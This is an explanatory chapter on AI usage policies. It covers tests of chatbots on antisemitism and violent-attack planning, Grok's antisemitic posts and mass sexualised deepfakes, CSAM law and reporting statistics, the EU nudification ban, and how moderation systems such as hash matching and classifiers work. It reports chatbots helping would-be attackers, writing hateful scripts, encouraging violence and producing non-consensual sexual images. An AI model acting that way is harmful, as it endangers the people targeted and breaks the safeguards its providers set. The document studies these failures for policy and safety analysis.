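The largest test of how chatbots handle hatred comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covered ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Between August and October 2025, ADL researchers ran more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics, grouped into anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremist narratives. They used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images. Both people and AI models assessed the answers. The researchers meant the prompts to resemble those of ordinary users, not of people trying to get round the safeguards.

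Claude scored highest of the six models, with 80 out of 100. ChatGPT came second with 57 and Grok last with 21 (Jewish Insider, 2026). Tom's Guide reported that Grok struggled to keep track of context in longer conversations and to analyse images and documents. All six models did better against old antisemitic tropes, such as Jewish control of the media, than against extremist material. In response to fairly simple requests, some also wrote hateful content, including a video script that blamed economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks".

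The ADL marked models down for failing to identify and refute harmful claims, so the scores don't measure how often models help people break a usage policy. The models did worst when summarising documents. A summary without a rebuttal could mislead a schoolchild, but a content moderator may want one, and asking for it doesn't violate any of the three policies. The ADL also treats anti-Zionist statements as a form of antisemitism, which is controversial, so part of each score depends on its own definition. The script is stronger evidence, because the model wrote the hateful material itself.

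The results may also overstate how well the chatbots perform in other languages. The ADL later compared answers in English and Persian. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reported that the chatbots "without exception" rejected antisemitism less effectively in Persian than in English. The usage policies do not distinguish between languages.

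### Tests of help with attacks

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, published a test of ten chatbots that it ran with CNN. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues.

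According to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, each scenario had four prompts. Two suggested that the user was thinking about violence, for example by describing a grudge and asking about earlier killers. The other two asked for practical help with things like places and weapons. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that the researchers included racist cues, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. So the test also measured whether a chatbot noticed coded hatred. The researchers ran everything twice and collected 720 answers, 72 from each chatbot.

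On average, the chatbots gave what the CCDH called actionable assistance about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time. Perplexity assisted in every case and Meta AI in 97%, while Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* put ChatGPT at 61%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 answers (68%) and discouraged violence in 76% of the 72, so it sometimes discouraged violence without refusing. Given the 12% average, the other nine chatbots discouraged violence only about 5% of the time.

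Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases. Gizmodo reported that it was playing a character from a Japanese cartoon series at the time. The role-play didn't make the suggestion harmless, since the user had asked about punishing a health insurance executive. Gizmodo also described My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, built on the same model. If so, the difference between the two products suggests that a developer's own settings can matter a great deal.

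The companies disputed the findings or said the problems were out of date. The Irish Examiner reported that OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and had since strengthened its model's refusals. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. In The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026), Google said the researchers had tested an older model. It said its current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts and gave no "actionable" information beyond what is available in a library or on the open web. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft also said it had made fixes, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers.

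Many of the answers contained public information such as school maps, so Google's point about libraries is fair if the question is whether a chatbot gives attackers new abilities. But the CCDH was mainly testing whether a chatbot would take earlier threatening messages into account when answering an innocent-looking request. A librarian who had just heard a boy talk about revenge on his classmates would probably not give him a map of the school.

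A more serious limitation is that the test included only users who appeared dangerous, so it couldn't show how often the same chatbots would refuse a new pupil looking for the school entrance or a hunter shopping for a rifle. A chatbot that refused every question would have had a perfect score. Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, argued from Claude's results that "the technology to prevent this harm exists". The results do show that refusing far more often was possible, but not how many legitimate users would be refused as well.

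Later tests suggest that newer models haven't solved the problem. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism asked AI models a series of questions and got seriously dangerous responses, according to McElroy (2026), in *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks*. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite their safety refusals.

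These tests begin with a user who already wants to do harm. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a benchmark called Elevate, which tests how chatbots respond when a user brings them a grievance instead. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, used it to test 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising people. Usage policies are poorly suited to that risk because a person who is lonely and angry at the world has not yet violated them.

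### Grok's posts of July 2025

A provider's own instructions can also cause hateful output. On 8 July 2025 Grok, which replies publicly to users on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. Its maker, xAI (now SpaceXSI), deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

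xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a change to the instructions that Grok received along with users' posts. The change had been active for 16 hours. It told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When a thread contained extremist views, Grok therefore tended to repeat them. According to the company, the underlying language model was not at fault.

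Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had earlier described Grok as too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. Some users did goad it, and a provider could treat deliberate goading as a violation. But how readily a chatbot goes along with provocation also depends on its training and instructions, which users don't control. xAI had to remove the instructions because, if it had only banned the users who provoked Grok, the chatbot could still have responded the same way to other extremist threads.

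The usage policy was of little use here because it restricts customers, not the instructions the provider gives its own model. The ADL ran its index in the months after the apology, and Grok still came last. This result is consistent with weaknesses that go deeper than one bad update, although the index tested different tasks.

### The free-speech objection

Much of the speech these rules forbid is legal, at least in the United States. The government there can't punish someone merely for publishing a racist essay or a poem that praises a bomber. Critics can reasonably object that a few companies now decide which lawful ideas people may get help expressing, even in a private draft. Vague wording makes this worse because cautious users will avoid more than the provider meant to ban.

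Providers justify these rules partly on safety grounds. OpenAI introduces its rules on threats and violence with the principle that everyone has a right to safety and security. Two cases cited by the CCDH and reported by the Irish Examiner offer some evidence for the concern. In one, a 16-year-old in Finland allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and plan before stabbing three girls at a school in 2025. In the other, a man consulted ChatGPT before blowing up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January of that year. Neither case shows that the attack would have failed without the chatbot.

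The companies also present themselves as defenders of open debate. OpenAI commits to "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create with AI" and promises to update rules that prove too restrictive. Anthropic forbids using its models to identify content for a government to censor. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. A provider has a better claim to set limits than a telephone company because its product writes the words, and the reaction to Grok's posts showed how quickly the public will hold the maker responsible for them.

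The objection is weak against bans on threats and direct incitement, which the law also restricts, though less broadly. It is stronger against Google's rule on insults and Anthropic's undefined "hateful behavior". Those companies could answer much of the objection by publishing definitions with examples of permitted satire, history and political argument. The October limits are harder to justify this way because they restrict accurate information about public events, regardless of the user's reasons.

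## Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent

Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries and every large provider forbids them, so the free-speech objection has little force here. Sexual images of adults are harder for a provider to judge, because the same picture can be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person in it consented.

### What counts as CSAM

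Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse or sexualisation of anyone under 18. American federal law still calls it child pornography and defines it more narrowly, as a visual depiction of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The federal definition covers photographs and videos, pictures altered to show an identifiable child in such conduct, and computer-generated images that a viewer couldn't tell from a photograph of a real child. It doesn't cover written stories. Drawings and cartoons mostly fall under a separate law on obscene images.

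This patchwork goes back to *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, partly because making them abused no child. Congress responded in 2003 with the wording about indistinguishable images and the separate offence for obscene ones. Courts are still working out how these laws apply to AI images. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin let stand charges of producing and distributing obscene AI-generated images of children, but dismissed a charge of possessing them at home, because an older precedent protects the private possession of obscene material. The government appealed.

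Usage policies avoid most of these distinctions. OpenAI prohibits CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated" and separately prohibits "sexualizing children", a rule that can apply even when there is no sex act or image. Anthropic applies its age limit of 18 everywhere, even in fiction, so a user in a country where the age of consent is 16 can't cite local law to get an erotic story about a 17-year-old.

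The policies also cover conduct that leads to abuse. Grooming means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them sexually. Anthropic's rule against it includes "generating content designed to impersonate a minor", so an adult may not use Claude to write messages in the voice of a 13-year-old to send to other children. Sextortion means threatening to share someone's sexual images unless they pay or send more. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, collects reports of child exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a picture and the offender used AI to make one. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, with or without AI, up from more than 36,000 the year before.

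### Why there are almost no exceptions

For most prohibited subjects, a good purpose can make a request acceptable. Under some policies, for example, a content moderator can ask for an extremist speech to test a filter. But testing an image filter with CSAM would probably be a crime, since American law forbids possessing it and has no general exemption for research. Providers face the same problem, and OpenAI complained in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it can't legally use even simulated CSAM to look for weaknesses in its own models.

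Another reason is that every new copy of a real image harms the child in it again. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and turned up more than 1.4 million times in material sent to the centre. Synthetic images can also have real victims, because offenders use AI to alter pictures of children who have already suffered abuse, or photographs of classmates. NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Even an entirely invented image can take up police time, because officers have to find out whether there is a child to rescue.

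As written, Google's general exception for artistic and scientific work also applies to its rule on child abuse, but Google can't make an illegal image legal. The rules allow people to discuss child abuse without sexualising a child, so a parent can ask how to recognise grooming, and an adult survivor can tell a chatbot what happened to them.

### The argument over fictional text

The ban is most disputable when it covers written fiction. Writing a story abuses no child, and prosecutors in the United States would have to prove the text obscene, which they rarely attempt. In *Ashcroft* the Supreme Court worried that a broad ban on sexual depictions of minors would threaten serious work, and mentioned *Romeo and Juliet*, whose heroine is 13. *Lolita* is narrated by an abuser who finds a child attractive. Someone writing a novel like it, or a memoir of their own abuse, could fairly object that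 a private draft hurts nobody.

OpenAI's experience gives some support to the other side. The company has seen users coax its models into writing stories in which adults abuse minors. It has also seen users upload actual CSAM as part of a fictional roleplay, which makes the fiction a way of using real images. Unlike a book, a chatbot can play the child, answer the user and continue for as long as the user likes. Whether this makes someone more likely to abuse a real child is an open question, and a provider that allowed it while waiting for the answer would be testing the effect on its own customers. A provider also has no obligation to write such a story, just as a publisher has no obligation to print it.

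The case for the ban is stronger, provided that "sexualize" keeps its ordinary meaning. That meaning covers a scene intended to arouse the reader, but not a chapter in which a woman remembers being abused at 12. However, an automated system has to tell the two apart, and neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's gives examples. A mistake would be less serious for a novelist than for someone who uploads a photograph, because OpenAI bans accounts for such stories but says it reports them to NCMEC "when apparent CSAM is involved".

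### The duty to report

American law requires companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services to report it to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, they must also report online enticement (communicating with a child in order to commit a sexual offence) and child sex trafficking. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time.

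The same statute doesn't require companies to monitor users or search for this material, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government compelled the search, a court could treat the company as an agent of the police and exclude evidence the company found without a warrant. At the end of 2025, 78 companies were voluntarily using NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints of known files. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but only a little over 300 sent any that year, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. A provider may send few reports because there is little abuse on its service or because it isn't searching for it.

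A report starts with the provider's staff or systems. OpenAI's reports can include the material itself and information about the user and the child. At NCMEC, software recognises files that the centre has seen before, and analysts label new ones with the type of content and the child's estimated age. NCMEC also tries to work out where the offence took place. If the report points to an American state, it goes to police there, usually through a regional Internet Crimes Against Children task force. Federal agencies get reports where the state is unknown. Most reports go abroad, because 77% of those in 2025 involved users outside the United States, and NCMEC has links with police in 170 countries and territories. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports that year. The police are responsible for investigating.

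A company can comply with the duty to report without giving the police anything they can act on. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information to establish where the offence happened. NCMEC named 12 companies whose reports lacked this information more than half the time, including Amazon AI Services, X.AI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. It noted that Amazon's and X.AI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

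### What the figures count

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content from January to June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It sent 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces in the same months of 2025, and 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces in the first half of 2024.

The 69% rise between 2025 and 2026 doesn't mean that 69% more people were offending, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user, or about one file that turns up in different places. OpenAI also counts supplements, which add information to an earlier report in the most serious cases, such as ongoing abuse. More users, better detection and more abuse would all raise the number, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

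OpenAI reports uploads and requests as well as outputs, so the figure of 126,226 is not a count of images that ChatGPT generated. Some users upload existing CSAM and ask for a detailed description of it, and others ask for an image and never get one. One report can contain several files, yet there were 371 fewer files than reports. If OpenAI counts a file each time it reports that file, as its notes suggest, at least 371 reports contained no file.

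NCMEC's totals for generative AI are even easier to misread. It counted 4,700 reports linked to AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, an earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gave 1.5 million. Amazon AI Services had sent 1.1 million of those after finding suspected CSAM in training data, and its reports contained no information that would help find an offender or a victim. By August 2026 the page gave a total of "more than 400,000", which is roughly what remains without Amazon's reports. An article that cites 1.5 million and one that cites 400,000 may therefore both be describing 2025. The newer total breaks down as follows.

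| What the report described | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
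| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | More than 200,000 |

In its annual report, NCMEC wrote that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. That matches the sum of the second, third and fourth rows, but the fourth is by far the largest, and "engaging with" a file could include asking a chatbot to describe it. Only about 7,000 reports clearly concern someone who made or had AI-generated material, and about half of the 400,000 can't be classified.

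Companies also undercount AI-generated material in their reports. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that sent them had marked just over 11,000 as such. Many of those files came from ordinary platforms rather than AI providers, so a provider's own reports can miss much of what users made with its model and posted elsewhere.

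### Intimate images and consent

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Examples include a nude picture that a woman sent to her boyfriend and he later posted online, and a fake nude made from a beach photo that a woman posted of herself. Both women chose to share the original picture, but neither agreed to what was later done with it.

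Anthropic's rule prohibits creating, distributing or threatening to share such images, and "tools designed to produce it". Someone who uses Claude to write code for an undressing app therefore breaks the policy even if Claude never handles a photograph.

Women in public life are frequent targets. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six female members. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. For 22, the researchers found a page that combined the politician's biography or portrait with a link to an undressing tool. Other cases were leftover search results. The count of eight is the better measure of existing images, but pages that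 invite strangers to make such images are also harmful.

Providers prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery, but they differ on sexual content that involves only consenting or fictional adults. Anthropic bans such content, including written sex scenes and erotic chat. Google bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with an exception for art and education. OpenAI's current policy prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual content and exposing minors to sexual material, but it has no general ban on sexual content.

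ChatGPT may still decline to write the scene. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would provide erotica to verified adults that December, but the company missed the date. xAI, now SpaceXSI, has been the most permissive of the four. TechSpot reported that xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025, and Davidson and colleagues found no specific rule against explicit material in the company's terms that November. The terms did prohibit depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner".

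A general ban on nudity stops adults from making lawful erotica, which they have a reasonable claim to do, but it also makes enforcement simpler. A provider with such a ban doesn't have to determine whether the woman in a picture exists or what she agreed to. xAI's approach required it to get both right millions of times.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to edit it. Many asked it to remove a woman's clothes or put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the result publicly, often where the woman could see it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), described pictures of women drenched in fluids or holding sex toys. The targets included celebrities, people who appeared to be ordinary users,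 and children.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

Several groups tried to count how many of these were sexual. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The CCDH, a watchdog, randomly sampled 20,000 images from an 11-day period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH classified 12,995 of them as sexualised with the help of AI, and scaled this up to about three million of the 4.6 million images it believed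 Grok had made.

Two earlier analyses are consistent with this. *Grok Unleashed*, which Bouchaud wrote for the nonprofit AI Forensics, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times estimate works out at about 8,000 an hour. The shares differ partly because the CCDH included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing, while the newspaper's figure covered only women.

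Grok almost certainly posted well over a million sexualised images in under two weeks. It is less clear how many were non-consensual, because none of the methods, as described, included a check for consent. If a man put himself in a bikini as a joke, as Musk did, the image could count towards the CCDH's total.

The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Even a tenth of that would be a serious failure, but the estimate is uncertain. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports the figure as "at least 23,000" CSAM images, but it is a central estimate, not a minimum. The CCDH's definition was also broader than the legal one, so a picture of a child in a swimsuit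 might count as sexualised without being illegal.

### What xAI changed

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the site to users who paid for certain premium features, which sharply reduced the volume of images. About a week later, the company announced that Grok's account on X would stop making pictures of real people in bikinis or similarly revealing clothes for any user. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

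In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) summarised a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok.com. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Clubic also noted that SpaceX, in a filing for its stock market listing, had put the legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million.

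xAI also went after users. In July it sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, as 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026) reported. Suing a customer is unusual, and it may deter a few others. But the company's rules had already prohibited pornographic likenesses and the sexualisation of children when the flood began, and the images stopped only when it changed what the tool would do. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. A team that size could not have reviewed images that were appearing at several thousand an hour.

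### Investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and most of these have been slow.

On 12 January, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to determine whether X broke its duties to protect users from illegal content, including CSAM and intimate image abuse. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act covers AI images that users share on a platform, but Katten, a law firm, explains that it leaves out some chatbots that people use only in private. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, after X had fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography. The investigation was still open then, and Ofcom had made no provisional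 finding. X could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The Commission could settle whether X was entitled to leave Grok out, but it had not reached a decision by 3 December.

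French prosecutors have gone further by opening a criminal investigation. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with help from Europol, and the investigation also covered Holocaust denial by Grok (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk was summoned for questioning on 20 April but didn't appear. On 7 May, Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that investigating judges had taken over the case and that the prosecutor wanted them to place Musk and three of his companies under formal investigation.

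In the United States, action has come mainly through the courts. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November 2026. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that both states accuse the company of deliberately giving Grok weak safeguards to attract users. X replied to the states with a long statement about protecting children. Three teenagers from Tennessee are also suing, in a case where abusers allegedly made sexual images of one of them from yearbook and school dance photographs.

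### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Union has since made the makers of AI tools responsible for what those tools can do. An amendment to its AI Act, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. The wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers a person's "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities". Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

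As agreed by negotiators in May, the ban covers both apps built for undressing people and systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A general-purpose image generator can therefore break the law if its only safeguard is a usage policy forbidding intimate images made without consent. National criminal law largely governs private users who make such images, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

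Shultz and colleagues, who wrote before the ban applied, wanted it to cover the gateway sites that lead people to these tools and the misuse of open-weight models. Someone who downloads such a model may be able to remove any safeguards its developer built in. They also pointed out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to take the images down, whereas American and British rules now require removal within 48 hours. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another provision when it has yet to enforce the Digital Services Act against X. But that act covers the platforms where images spread, while the ban applies to standalone apps whose users never post anything.

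The ban might not have covered much of what Grok posted in January. A realistic fake picture of a woman in a bikini is humiliating, but it may not show her intimate parts or a sexual act. The Commission's draft guidelines could clarify which images the ban covers. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027.

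## How automated systems detect violations

Users send a large provider millions of messages a day, far more than its staff could read, so software screens them first for violations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among its methods. These can check files on upload, prompts, answers as the model generates them, finished conversations, and weeks of an account's history.

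Suppose a man uploads a photo of his neighbour's house and asks a chatbot for an anonymous letter that will frighten the neighbour into moving away. The photo is harmless by itself, but the prompt suggests a violation, and the strongest evidence may come later if he keeps rewording the request.

### The upload: hash matching

The first check compares the photo with lists of files already identified as illegal. To do this quickly, a program computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash. An exact hash such as SHA-256 depends on every bit in the file, so it matches only perfect copies and not, for example, a resized version of the picture.

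A perceptual hash depends on what an image looks like. Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces an image to a 16-by-16 grid of numbers describing its coarse patterns of light and dark. It then replaces each of these 256 numbers with a 1 if it is above their median and a 0 otherwise. Resizing or compressing the image changes only some of these digits. PDQ also calculates a quality score, so a system can ignore images with too few features to fingerprint reliably, such as a photo of a clear sky.

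The program compares two images by counting the positions where their fingerprints differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. The recommended limit for PDQ is 31, so two images match if at least 225 of the 256 digits agree. Two random strings of digits would differ in about 128 places and almost never in 31 or fewer, but photographs aren't random, and two portraits with similar lighting can have more similar fingerprints than chance would predict. Raising the limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

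Anthropic calculates a perceptual hash for every image that users send through its own services and compares it with NCMEC's database of known CSAM. If an image matches, the company gives NCMEC information about the input and the account, and notifies the user or organisation. OpenAI matches uploads against CSAM that its child safety team has flagged and against a library vetted by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for protecting children.

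Hash matching can't recognise a newly generated image until someone has found it, reviewed it and added its fingerprint to a database. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, NCMEC now offers a list of AI-generated CSAM too. That list helps only when offenders recirculate a synthetic image that is already on it.

Providers therefore need a second tool that can detect new material by classifying what an image shows. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* describes a range of methods, from exact hashes to machine learning, that require increasing amounts of computation. OpenAI runs Thorn's CSAM classifier on uploaded content. A cloud company may add its own check. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that Google screens requests to the Claude models it hosts for suspected CSAM images, separately from Anthropic's filters, so two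 companies can examine the same upload.

### Blocklists

A blocklist is a list of words, web addresses or account details that a system blocks or flags whenever they appear. OpenAI names blocklists among its methods but doesn't say what is on them. Its advice to developers gives some idea. OpenAI recommends blocking keywords and web addresses associated with CSAM, and suggests using the email addresses and device IDs of known offenders to keep them out.

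Blocklists are fast and cheap to run, and their matches are easy to explain, but they match characters rather than meaning. A list that included the neo-Nazi code 88 would also flag birthday slogans. The letter to the neighbour might contain no unusual words, so a list could miss it. Blocklists work best for terms that have almost no innocent use.

### The prompt: trained classifiers

A classifier can detect the threat in the man's request even if he uses ordinary words. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the traditional way to build one. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns which patterns separate the two groups. It never receives the policy itself, so it may miss a polite threat if all the threats in its examples are crude.

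A classifier usually scores content for each category, and the operator sets a threshold above which content is flagged. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent messages.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that developers can call from their own products, scores text and images in 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on committing illicit acts. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current version, built on the company's GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Moderation* gives the example of a frame from a war film. The endpoint flags it for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38. The flag only describes what the picture shows, since uploading the frame doesn't break any rule.

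The endpoint's categories also differ from those in OpenAI's usage policy. The policy has no general ban on hate speech, but the endpoint has a category for it, with a list of protected attributes that includes nationality and caste. Abuse of an unprotected group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. The endpoint also scores sexual content, which the policy doesn't generally prohibit. It has no separate categories for gambling or academic dishonesty, which the policy does prohibit.

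A low score can also be misleading. Seven of the 13 categories, including hate and sexual content involving minors, cover only text, so an image submitted alone scores 0 in them, even if it is a racist poster. For child abuse images, OpenAI now has a separate CSAM Image Classifier, which approved organisations can use.

Developers can request scores for both the prompt and the answer. The model still writes its answer, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. OpenAI advises treating them as signals and not as an automatic decision to block, partly because a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. For example, a reply explaining why the chatbot won't threaten the neighbour might be flagged. Developers may also have to adjust their thresholds when OpenAI upgrades the underlying model, since the same message can then get a different score.

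Microsoft is stricter by default with the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. If a prompt or an answer exceeds the severity threshold for a category, the service blocks the request and returns an error that identifies the category. Customers can configure these settings.

Meta's Llama Guard models, first released in December 2023, are language models that Meta trained to classify conversations. The operator provides a list of prohibited categories along with a prompt or an answer, and the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", adding the codes of any categories that apply. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, also accepts images.

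Anyone can download Llama Guard and run it alongside an open-weight model, so a company hosting such a model can screen traffic that the model's provider never sees. This screening is voluntary, though, and people running the model at home for a prohibited purpose have little reason to screen their own use.

### Models that apply a written policy

The operator of Llama Guard can change the list of categories in its prompt. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models released in October 2025, a developer supplies a complete written policy along with the content to check. The model works through the problem in text, then returns a decision and its reasoning.

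For the letter, a policy could include veiled threats but exclude obvious jokes between friends. If the developer later decides that jokes about arson should count, they only need to change one sentence of the policy, while a traditional classifier would need new labelled examples and another round of training. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, a subject for which few companies have thousands of labelled examples.

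OpenAI developed the method for Safety Reasoner, an internal model it trained by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. When the company launches a new product, it often starts with stricter policies and a lot of computing power for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. For image generation and the video tool Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks each output step by step and can block it before it is finished.

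OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models by giving them several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert labels under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was based on and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. This strict scoring makes the models look less accurate than they are on individual policies. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

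OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are also slow and expensive to run on everything. Their written reasoning helps developers find mistakes, but it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so it isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its decision.

A model that reads the written policy makes most sense for a new harm or an unusual rule, and a trained classifier for a well-documented harm. The quality of the policy also matters more for a model that reads it than for a trained classifier. Anthropic bans "hateful behavior" without defining it, so the rule would give such a model as little guidance as it gives a human reader. A provider that used the model to enforce that rule would presumably need a longer internal version.

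### The answer: cascades

Providers can use slow checks if they run them on only a small part of the traffic. In a cascade, a fast check screens everything and a slower one examines whatever the first check flags. For biology and self-harm, for example, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then reviews.

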